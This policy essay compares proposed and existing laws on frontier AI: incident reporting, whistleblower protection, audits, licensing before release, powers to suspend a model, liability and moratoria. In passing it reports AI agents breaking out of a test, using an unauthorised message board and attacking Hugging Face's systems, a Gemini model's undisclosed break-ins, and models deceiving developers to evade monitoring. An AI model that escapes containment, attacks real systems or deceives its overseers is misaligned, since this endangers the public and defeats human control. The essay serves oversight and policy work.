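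### Why near misses matter

A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are useful to regulators because they are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Suppose a fault lets AI agents escape from tests 50 times a year, and one escape in 100 injures somebody. A regulator that hears only about injuries would get about one case every two years. If it heard about every escape, it would have 50 cases to study after one year, and there would be a 60% chance that nobody had yet been hurt.

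California, New York and Illinois mostly require reports of the injuries. Their laws define a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

1. Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

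Only the fourth event covers a near miss. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, the theft alone would not be reportable under the first event, even though it might be the most important thing a government could learn that year.

Nobody reported a death or injury from the Hugging Face attack, and the damage appears to have been far below the $1 billion legal threshold for a catastrophe, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell under the fourth heading. The state could argue that the agents were deceiving the company to evade its controls when they used an unauthorised message board and broke out of their test. OpenAI could reply that breaking out isn't the same as deceiving, or that it had designed the test to provoke hacking. Both arguments are reasonable, so it is unclear whether the law requires companies to report the kind of event that most alarmed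 people in 2026.

California's SB 53 was already in force during the four months in which Google did not disclose the break-ins by its Gemini model. The law probably did not require Google to report them to the state unless the model had also deceived Google in the way the law describes. Any report would have been confidential, so the law was unlikely to make such incidents public.

Reporting deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident, but they can still matter. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack. If the attack counted as an incident, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July, and California's 15-day rule by 4 August. Neither rule would have required a report during the week before OpenAI knew, because the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened.

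The reports can also be very short. California requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Developers don't have to report how many agents were running at the time, so officials couldn't calculate how often such failures happen. New York's regulator can make rules requiring more information after an incident, so it could fix part of this without new legislation.

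Incident reporting rules can cover more than injuries. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would count any loss of control and any unauthorised access to model weights as incidents. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a summary of the bill, does not mention injury. Companies that sign the European code of practice agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

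If the definition of a reportable incident is too broad, a regulator could receive thousands of trivial reports a month and miss an important one. Developers run huge numbers of tests, and models misbehave in many of them, often because the tests are designed to make them do so. A sensible rule might cover any case in which a model acts outside the environment its developer intended, or someone gets unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

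### Employees who report a danger

A regulator can't easily tell when a company has failed to report something, but the company's own staff may know. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe the developer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk.

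A large developer also has to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee monthly updates and normally show the reports to its directors every quarter. If the company punishes an employee, the employee has to show that the report was a contributing factor. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. This high standard should make managers think carefully before dismissing someone who has just raised a concern.

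The main gap is in who counts as a protected employee. An engineer who works on training data and sees an agent escape may not be responsible for safety incidents, and so would not be protected under these provisions. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected crime or breach of the rules, but an alarming event may involve neither.

Illinois adopted similar protections. New York's final law has none, and legislators also dropped the third-party audits that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York requires faster reports than California but gives less protection to the people most likely to notice when a report is missing.

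### What an auditor needs to see

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent verification as Illinois's main addition to the earlier state laws. An auditor checks whether a developer did what its framework promised. The published framework contains only the promises, so the auditor also needs to see the full test results, the record of who approved a release and what they knew, the logs of internal use, and any warnings that staff raised. Interviews with staff would also help, because records can be incomplete.

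The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of published documents (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). To protect trade secrets and security, the developer can require auditors to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking or copying. These limits are understandable, since an auditor's laptop holding details about a frontier model would be an obvious target for spies, but they also make it harder for anyone else to check the auditor's work.

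The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, how it departed from the requirements and how good its internal controls are. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient.

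Financial auditors face similar pressure, but they have detailed accounting standards to apply. If a company counts a loan as income, two competent accountants should agree that this is an error. Illinois asks AI auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which cover how to conduct an audit. There is no agreed standard yet for how safe a frontier model has to be, so the auditor mostly has to measure the developer against the developer's own framework.

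Auditing developers against their own promises can make the more careful one look worse. Suppose one developer promises to run 20 dangerous-capability tests on every model and completes 19. Another promises only to "take account of" such risks, and holds a meeting about them. The auditor would have to report a deviation at the first company and might find none at the second, although the first has been much more careful. A minister who read only the audit summaries would then trust the less careful company more.

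AISI's planned voluntary standards could give auditors better criteria, if they are specific. An auditor could check a requirement that a person be able to shut down every internal agent within five minutes by asking for a demonstration, but would struggle to check a requirement to "monitor AI agents appropriately".

An annual audit may also be too slow for AI, since an auditor might spend months examining safeguards on models that the company has already replaced. The audit could still be worthwhile because a company's habits, such as managers ignoring their safety team, change more slowly than its products.

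### Britain's cyber bill

Britain has no equivalent AI law, but its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require faster reporting of attacks. The version introduced in November 2025 covers data centres, companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and operators of essential services such as energy, water, transport and healthcare. They would have to notify their regulator and the NCSC of a significant incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, and send a fuller report within 72 hours.

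The first notice helps protect other targets, because attackers often use the same method on many of them. If a water company reports an intrusion on Monday, the NCSC can warn other water companies on Tuesday. The bill would also extend the current rules to incidents that are likely to have a significant effect but haven't had one yet, so it would cover near misses better than the American state laws do.

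However, the reporting duty falls on the organisation under attack, which may not know whether the attacker is a criminal, an AI agent or both. Hugging Face did not know in July, and only OpenAI had the logs needed to find out. Parliament could extend the duty to AI incidents by requiring developers to report when they have reason to think one of their models has attacked a real system, escaped a test or evaded its monitoring. The NCSC could then match a victim's report with a developer's.

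This extension would need some care because the bill is built around services that people in Britain depend on, and an experiment in a Californian laboratory isn't one of them. Parliament could apply the duty to any developer that offers a frontier model in Britain, wherever the incident happens, but the duty would be harder to enforce against a company with few British staff or assets. Parliament would also need to choose who receives the reports. They should probably go to both the NCSC, which knows more about intrusions, and AISI, which is better placed to understand why an agent misbehaved.

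### What the US Congress might do

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have required developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to undergo independent audits every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In return, the draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, Roll Call (2026) reported. States could still have regulated how people used AI, for example in hiring.

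The sponsors' offices said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Trade unions, consumer groups and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. Some conservatives also disliked it. Texas Republican Chip Roy called overriding state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

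Companies have a reasonable argument for one national rule, since complying with 50 different ones would take up time that staff could spend on safety. But states have so far largely copied one another's laws on catastrophic risk, so each additional law adds less work than a different one would. A federal ban on such state laws would also remove duties already in force in California before anyone knew how well the federal replacement worked.

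In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the frontier provisions into the narrower Frontier Act. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive incident reports and license auditors. Within 180 days, the department would have to start or complete separate rules for licensing auditors and for the minimum contents of a safety framework. Minimum requirements could fix the main weakness of the state laws, which is that a developer can pass an audit by promising very little.

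Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. AVERI has an obvious interest in audits, but Purser had criticised the June draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post, was more critical. It pointed out that the bill would still displace all three state safety laws and no longer included the June draft's whistleblower protections, so an employee could be fired for reporting an incident through the new federal channel.

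The midterm elections on 3 November changed the politics. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the Frontier Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. That would address the AISI directors' central worry more directly than any law now in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

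According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell wants developers to report loss of control over agents, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement, and Representative Deborah Ross has a bill to help people report AI flaws voluntarily. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, will join the House in January and wants independently verified safety standards. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

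None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. If Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Trahan's rewrite may please her own party, but losing Obernolte's support would make those votes harder to get.

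### Is this a proportionate response?

The case for these laws is that they gather evidence with little burden on companies. A government doesn't need to believe in a high chance of catastrophe to ask a company with $500 million in revenue to explain how it handles dangerous models. Many of the companies had already written such explanations, so the extra work falls mainly on those that had not. Under the British proportionality test, it is hard to think of a less intrusive measure that would produce the same information. Voluntary disclosure would be milder, but Google's silence suggests that it would produce less.

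The European Commission's guidance on precaution also supports this approach, since it recommends making someone responsible for producing the missing evidence. Usually only a developer can say what its models do inside its laboratory. Incident reports and audits could eventually narrow the disagreement between people who expect disaster and people who don't, though FRI's experience with forecasters suggests this would happen slowly.

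A report reduces a risk only if somebody acts differently because of it. The Turkish authorities had an expert warning about the rubbish tip and still didn't prevent the explosion. If a quarterly summary showed that a developer was losing track of what its AI systems were building, California's emergency office could pass on some information and the attorney general could enforce the company's own framework. But neither could use SB 53 to make the company stop if the framework allowed it to continue.

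An audit could even make things slightly worse by reassuring people too much. Ministers might hear that a company had passed and assume its models were safe, when the auditor had confirmed only that the company followed its own plan. The British government's campaign about beef shows that official reassurance can continue long after the evidence stops supporting it.

Critics are right that these laws give little protection on their own, but that is a reason to combine them with other powers rather than abandon them. Publishing a document probably wouldn't, by itself, reduce the chance of a catastrophe enough to justify the cost of even a cheap disclosure duty. The duty would be much easier to justify if officials were ready to use the information to warn hospitals sooner, refuse a government contract or avoid a mistaken ban on a safe model.

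There is hardly any public evidence yet of how well the laws work. New York's isn't in force, Illinois won't require audits until 2028, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce its first yearly report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report will combine and anonymise the incidents, so readers may not be able to tell which company had them. If it lists none, that could mean that developers had a safe year, that they failed to report incidents, or that events like the Hugging Face attack didn't count as critical safety incidents.

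## What would approval before release and powers to stop a model involve?

British ministers can ask a developer to hold back a dangerous model, but no law gives them a specific power to order it. In November 2026 a committee of MPs proposed a regulator that could delay a release, pause training or suspend a service. Suspension is the simplest of these powers to design, because the regulator needs evidence about only one model at one time. Approval before release is harder, because developers would have to prove a model safe and there is no agreed standard for what counts as safe. The case for it is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

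### What the MPs proposed

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. Labour's Liam Byrne chairs the committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), and agreed the report four weeks later.

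The MPs are not hostile to AI. They calculated from OECD estimates that it could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but argued that people won't adopt technology they don't trust. They found ten gaps in Britain's safeguards:

1. Nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
2. Officials have no legal right of access to models.
3. Developers don't need anyone independent to verify their safety claims.
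4. Controls on training, containment and use inside the laboratory are too weak.
5. Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They don't have to report incidents.
7. No public body can restrict or halt a model.
8. There are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. People harmed by AI have inadequate routes to compensation.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

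To close the gaps, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could require developers to have outsiders check their safety claims, halt risky training runs and tests, delay or ban a release, and shut down services with uncontrollable risks. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Britain already runs monetary policy in a similar way, with ministers setting the inflation target and the Bank of England setting interest rates.

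LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), which argued for a ban on superintelligence, proposed making AISI itself the regulator because it already has the experts. A separate regulator would have to compete with AISI and the AI companies for the same few people. But AISI depends on companies' cooperation, and they might tell its researchers less if it could also shut down their products. A separate regulator seems better, as long as it can call on AISI's staff and doesn't have to repeat their tests.

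Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had also called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, was mainly concerned with harms that are already happening, such as sexualised deepfakes and prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities. It wants the law to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and impose heavier duties where the risk is higher. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the banned uses would include subliminal techniques, and the committee wants a public consultation on the details.

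The two committees agree that somebody should be able to stop a dangerous system before release, but they would give a regulator different work. The human rights committee's regulator would cover the whole supply chain, including every employer or police force that uses AI, while the business committee is most worried about a few developers. Parliament could give both jobs to one body, but complaints about everyday uses would probably take up most of its time unless it had a separate team for frontier models.

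### Permission before release

To get a licence from a regulator, a developer would submit a safety case, as airlines do before flying through volcanic ash. The developer would describe what could go wrong and give evidence that the risk is low enough. For a model that might help someone make a virus, the simplest argument is that it couldn't give useful help even without safeguards. Testers can check this by switching the safeguards off and asking it hard questions. If the model can help, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will stop people from getting that help, which is harder to prove.

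OpenAI can no longer make the simple claim about hacking, because its models broke into AISI's Zero Energy network. A licence for GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore depend largely on how well its safeguards work.

Under the business committee's plan, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to provide evidence for their claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, the Society for Computers & Law reported. Developers update their models often, so the regulator could have to carry out ten assessments a year or several hundred, depending on the definition of "material".

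A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, which greatly increases the evidence needed. A regulator can show that safeguards fail by finding one reliable way around them. To show with 95% confidence that the safeguards fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of attack the testers had thought of.

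AISI got around the safeguards of every system it had tested by the end of 2025, so a regulator that required unbreakable safeguards would have refused them all. If it had required only reasonable efforts, it might have refused none. The first of the committee's ten gaps therefore has to be closed before the fifth. Until ministers say how much risk is too much, a licensing official would have to make that political choice alone for each model.

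Supporters of licensing often compare AI to medicines. Computer Weekly reported that existing British regulators such as Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office can't approve or refuse a new AI product, and that the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti drew the comparison with the pharmaceutical industry when those regulators gave evidence. The comparison is a good one for the burden of proof. But a medicines regulator approves a drug for particular conditions and the drug then stays the same, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses and its developer can change it overnight.

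Licensing fails badly if the regulator approves a dangerous model, because customers may then trust it more than they would have without a licence. A slow regulator keeps useful models from hospitals and security teams for months. Officials would constantly hear about these delays from developers and customers, so they might become too lenient.

### Control inside the laboratory

A licence required only for release would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was testing its agents internally. The business committee wants safeguards to apply during development as well. A regulator could make a developer register large training runs, isolate agents from the internet during dangerous tests, and stop at agreed points to check what a model can do. It could also require a company to get permission before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has promised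 to wait 14 days before doing this, which is a voluntary version of the rule.

Officials would need to see much more than they do now. A large training run requires a data centre that draws a lot of power and is hard to hide, but an inspector outside can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The regulator would need the company's logs, or its own staff working there. According to Byrne's (2026) transcript of the exchange, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham told MPs that independent experts might work within the laboratories.

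Access is of limited use if the company controls what the experts can report. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how Anthropic uses AI to keep AI safe. The company may have had good security reasons, but readers can't judge them. A law could let evaluators send their full findings to the regulator, even if the public saw only part of them.

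Dividing the burden of proof between developers and regulators makes sense. A developer that wants to test 1,200 hacking agents should have to show beforehand that they can't get out. If the regulator wants to stop an ordinary training run, it should have to explain what it fears and what the developer could do to resume.

A company could get around these controls by splitting a large training run into several smaller ones or by describing risky work as safety research. Better training methods could also produce a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold. The regulator could judge models on their abilities as well as their size, but it would often learn about those abilities only after training had finished.

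### Open weights

Burnham said developers should concentrate on getting models into "the hands of good actors". If he meant this as a rule, it would be hard to reconcile with publishing the weights of a very capable model, since the developer can't choose who downloads them. The business committee noted that Chinese developers release more and more open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control.

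A government could ban developers from publishing the weights of models above a certain level of capability, or allow publication only under certain conditions. For example, it might require a developer to offer the model only on the developer's own servers for the first six months, so that testers could find dangerous uses while the company could still withdraw it. It might also require the developer to leave detailed material on dangerous viruses out of the training data, since this is harder to undo than a safeguard added later.

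Before a developer publishes a model's weights, testers would have to examine versions modified the way a criminal might modify them. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse, so testing only the original version would reveal too little. The developer should have to prove that the modified model is still safe enough, because nobody can correct a mistake after the weights are published.

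These rules achieve little if an equally capable model is already available to download. It is therefore useful for a regulator to assess how much harm a new model would add, which may be a lot for the first open model that can break into defended networks and very little for the tenth. This assessment can change quickly because open models now follow the best closed ones on cyber tasks within months. A British ban would also not stop people from downloading a foreign company's open model, and spies could steal weights that a developer never meant to publish. At best, a national ban might delay the spread of a dangerous ability for a few months. The delay could still be valuable if hospitals used it to repair their systems, but the ban would restrict researchers and small companies that rely on open models for legitimate work.

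### Suspending a model

A suspension order requires a company to stop offering all or part of a model already in use. The regulator would first need to know which model is dangerous, where it is running and who depends on it. The order could range from blocking one function or excluding some customers to suspending the whole service.

In October, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told the business committee that his company would treat a warning from AISI or the security services as a top priority, and could halt training or deployment if it controlled the model. Lord Booth Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if an agency gave it convincing evidence of danger. But TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* also reported that other companies can host these models on their own computers, and that the developers do not always control those copies.

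A suspension power that applied only to developers could leave a model running on other companies' servers. The law would also have to cover cloud companies and other hosts, and the regulator would need an up-to-date list of them before an emergency. It should rehearse shutdowns using that list, because an untested procedure may not work.

A regulator should have to give evidence of danger when it orders a developer to suspend a model. After that, the developer is better placed than the regulator to show that a repair works. A short suspension can lapse automatically unless the regulator renews it, so that an official can't leave it in place out of caution. The order would still not stop an open-weight model, and ministers might hesitate to use it against a closed model that thousands of doctors were relying on at the time.

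In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have a bill that would require AI companies to include a "kill switch" that a person can operate, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The switch would enable a company to stop its system, while a suspension power would let officials require the company to do so. A government needs both, because a company can't obey an order to stop a system if it has no way to stop it, and a company with a working switch may not want to use it.

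### Powers that governments already have

Britain has a very broad emergency law, and the European Union has a narrower one made for AI. The table compares them with the main proposals.

| | When officials could act | What they could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (UK, in force) | During an emergency or when one is about to occur | Make almost any rule that is necessary and proportionate | Expires after 30 days |
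| EU AI Act (in force) | When a developer breaks the rules or its model raises serious concern | Require repairs, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Covers models on the market |
| Commons committee (proposed) | When a high-risk system's risks are not under control | Pause training, delay or ban deployment, suspend services | Ministers have not set the risk limits |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (US, proposed) | Before deployment of the most advanced models | Make the developer take part in federal tests | Doesn't require the model to pass |
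| Lieu-Moran bill (US, proposed) | Before any danger arises | Make the company build in a kill switch | Can't recall copies |

Under the Civil Contingencies Act, an emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths and disruption to supplies of money, water or energy. Before making emergency regulations, ministers must be satisfied that the regulations are necessary and urgent, that existing law might be too slow or too weak, and that their effect is proportionate to the emergency. Regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

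If AI agents were disabling the electricity network, ministers could probably use the Act to make British data centres disconnect the model responsible. They could not use it on the basis of the AISI directors' letter, which describes a trend rather than a particular imminent disaster. The Act is also a poor substitute for preparation. Officials would have to write the rules during the crisis, and the regulations couldn't create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison. Ministers did not use these powers even during Covid-19, when they relied on other laws.

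The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. Before ordering anything, it can open a discussion with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding. If an evaluation produces serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a company that refuses to comply.

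European developers and importers still don't need permission to release a model, so the Commission has to find the problem and justify its response. The Commission can restrict models on the market, but the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before that point, so it would find it hard to act against a model that only the developer's own staff used. Recalling an open-weight model would remove it from official download sites but not from the computers of people who already had it.

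### What Congress and Amodei want

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough, Solender reported. The bill would place the programme in the Department of Energy, and developers that deployed an advanced model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. That is far heavier than California's maximum of $1 million per violation, because the sum grows until the developer complies.

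The bill falls short of a licence, however, because a developer would have to take part in the tests but could release the model whatever the result. Officials therefore wouldn't have to set a pass mark before they have enough experience of testing. But the government could discover a dangerous ability and still need another law to stop the release. The Frontier Act would let the government stop a release, but only against an imminent catastrophic risk.

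Amodei has proposed principles for legislation as well as announcing his own company's delay. According to IBTimes UK, the principles in his November essay include risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators, and measures to manage the pace of frontier development. Most of this resembles the British committee's plan. The measures on pace could go further than any licence for individual models, since a regulator might approve every model on its merits and still think the industry was moving too fast to check its own work. It isn't obvious how such a rule should measure pace. A limit on computing power would be the easiest to check, but it would miss progress from better methods.

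### Making developers pay for the damage

A government can also leave developers free to release a model and make them pay if it causes harm. A company that expects to pay should take precautions without an official telling it which ones. The human rights committee found that developers currently have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have less money and are less able to prevent the harm. A hospital that buys a chatbot, for example, can't inspect how the developer trained it.

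In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the damage, which is difficult when only the developer has the records. Under strict liability, the victim would have to prove only that the model caused the damage. Either way, somebody has to trace the harm to a particular model. Investigators have not established which tool, if any, the people who attacked the Department for Work and Pensions used, so nobody could bring such a claim yet. A duty to keep logs would help, but logs would rarely exist for an open-weight model that a criminal ran at home.

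The deeper problem with liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs £50 million and reduces the chance of a £1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. It is worth £100 million to society, so the company ought to take it. But if the company could pay at most £100 billion before going bankrupt, the precaution would save it only £10 million on average, so it would have a financial reason to skip it. Liability therefore works less well for the catastrophes in the official warnings than for moderate harms, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

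Compulsory insurance could improve on this, because the developer would pay a premium before any disaster happened. An insurer might charge less if the developer kept its weights secure, and could send inspectors to check. British law already makes operators of nuclear sites liable without proof of fault, up to a limit, and requires them to have insurance or other financial cover.

But insurers usually set premiums from records of past losses, which don't exist for an AI catastrophe. They might set the wrong price or refuse to sell cover. If nobody sold the compulsory policy, the rule would amount to a ban that Parliament had not voted for. To avoid this, the government could require cover only up to a fixed sum, but taxpayers or victims would bear any losses above it.

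### A moratorium

A moratorium would stop a whole category of development, whether or not anyone had found a fault in a particular model. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the group Irreplaceable has started a campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers have backed calls to prohibit superintelligence, and one parliamentarian has introduced a private member's bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

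The first difficulty is deciding what the law forbids. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses human abilities, but testers can't confirm that a model does so until somebody has built it. A workable ban would have to stop development earlier, for example when a model reaches a fixed amount of computing power or when AI systems carry out AI research without human supervision. The computing limit would be easier to check, but the research limit is closer to what worries AISI's directors.

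A moratorium also requires the most thorough monitoring, because it would fail if even one well-equipped developer continued in secret. Satellites can locate large data centres, just as they let each superpower count the other's missile silos in the 1980s, but inspectors would have to go inside to know what a data centre was doing. Chips and training methods would also keep improving during a moratorium, so companies might build a much more capable model soon after it ended.

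Unless the ban was meant to be permanent, governments would need a condition for lifting it. OpenAI has written that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", as LabourList noted. Governments could adopt that condition and require developers to prove they have met it, but there is no agreed test for this.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in September that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary energy and data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to train a large language model. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the lawyer John Buyers said Narayan was overstating the legal position. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without permission, but this is usually a civil matter, and a developer can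 buy a licence. A shortage of data centres in Britain also doesn't protect British people from a system trained abroad.

### The argument over approval powers

Labour's election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2024, the minister Peter Kyle said he would legislate within a year to make companies honour their voluntary agreements on testing before release (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). Anonymous Labour sources later said ministers had delayed the bill to please the Trump administration.

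Narayan now says he won't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He also told the human rights committee, in evidence on the UK Parliament website, that "static forms of regulation" may not suit AI. This is a good argument against writing today's tests into an Act of Parliament, but a weaker one against giving a regulator lasting powers and letting it update the tests.

The most persuasive reason for approval before release is that published weights cannot be recalled, whatever penalty follows, even if AISI discovers within days that the model can help make a virus. Supporters also point out that developers have a conflict of interest. Companies told the business committee that they would not release unsafe models, but MPs heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive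 contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet. Even a sincere executive may find it hard to judge an ambiguous test result fairly when a delay would cost billions of dollars.

OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that the company called in September for mandatory national rules that would include independent assessments and set out when development should slow or stop. OpenAI also wants the rules to focus on the largest companies. It could afford to comply more easily than a smaller rival, so it may benefit from the regulation it wants.

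The main practical objection is that nobody has shown the tests are good enough to decide who may sell a model. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the regulator would block nine of the ten dangerous ones and also 99 safe ones, so only one refusal in 12 would be correct. That error rate might be acceptable if a refusal meant another month of testing and a wrong approval could kill thousands of people. It would be very hard to defend if each refusal lasted for years. Regulators could therefore use a weak test to decide which models to examine more closely, but they shouldn't treat its result as final.

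Opponents also fear regulatory capture, in which an industry influences its regulator so much that the rules protect existing companies from competition. A Lords committee called this risk "real and growing" in 2024, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Despite this concern, and although it thought fears about human existence were exaggerated, the committee wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. The risk of capture does affect how the tests should work, because a test costing £10 million would be a minor expense for OpenAI but might force a small company to give up. The government could pay for smaller developers' tests or exempt models that are clearly less capable than those already on sale.

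House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that Congress should not "smother American innovation", and Trump has dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Even if Trump is wrong about the danger, a badly run licensing system could still hold back innovation, as Johnson fears. A suspension power that officials rarely use is much less likely to do so.

Ministers could misuse these powers, an objection that deserves more attention in Britain. People increasingly rely on AI models for information, so a government that can withhold a licence could press a company to make its chatbot less critical of ministers, perhaps without putting the request in writing. Approval powers are more open to this abuse than suspension powers, because the company needs the government's consent for every important release. The business committee said that companies, the public and Parliament should know who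 sets the limits, on what evidence and with what right of challenge. A law could go further by restricting the regulator to a short list of dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and by making it publish its reasons. This would make it harder for ministers to punish a company for its politics, though they would probably still appoint the people who run the regulator.

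## What would controls cost, and how much could one country's controls achieve?

Making a few frontier developers report incidents and accept outside checks would probably cost less than £200 million a year, but delaying every new AI product by three months could cost Britain billions. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a British law can do little about accidents in their laboratories or criminals abroad who use their models. The most expensive measures are therefore hard to justify unless other countries adopt them too, and President Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme".

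### Compliance

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a company supplying an average high-risk AI system, worth about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the Act's cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years.

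Laurer, Renda and Yeung replied in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had applied a cost meant for high-risk systems to all spending on AI. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk. Correcting for that alone would cut the €31 billion to between about €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion. Renda had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures, so he wasn't neutral.

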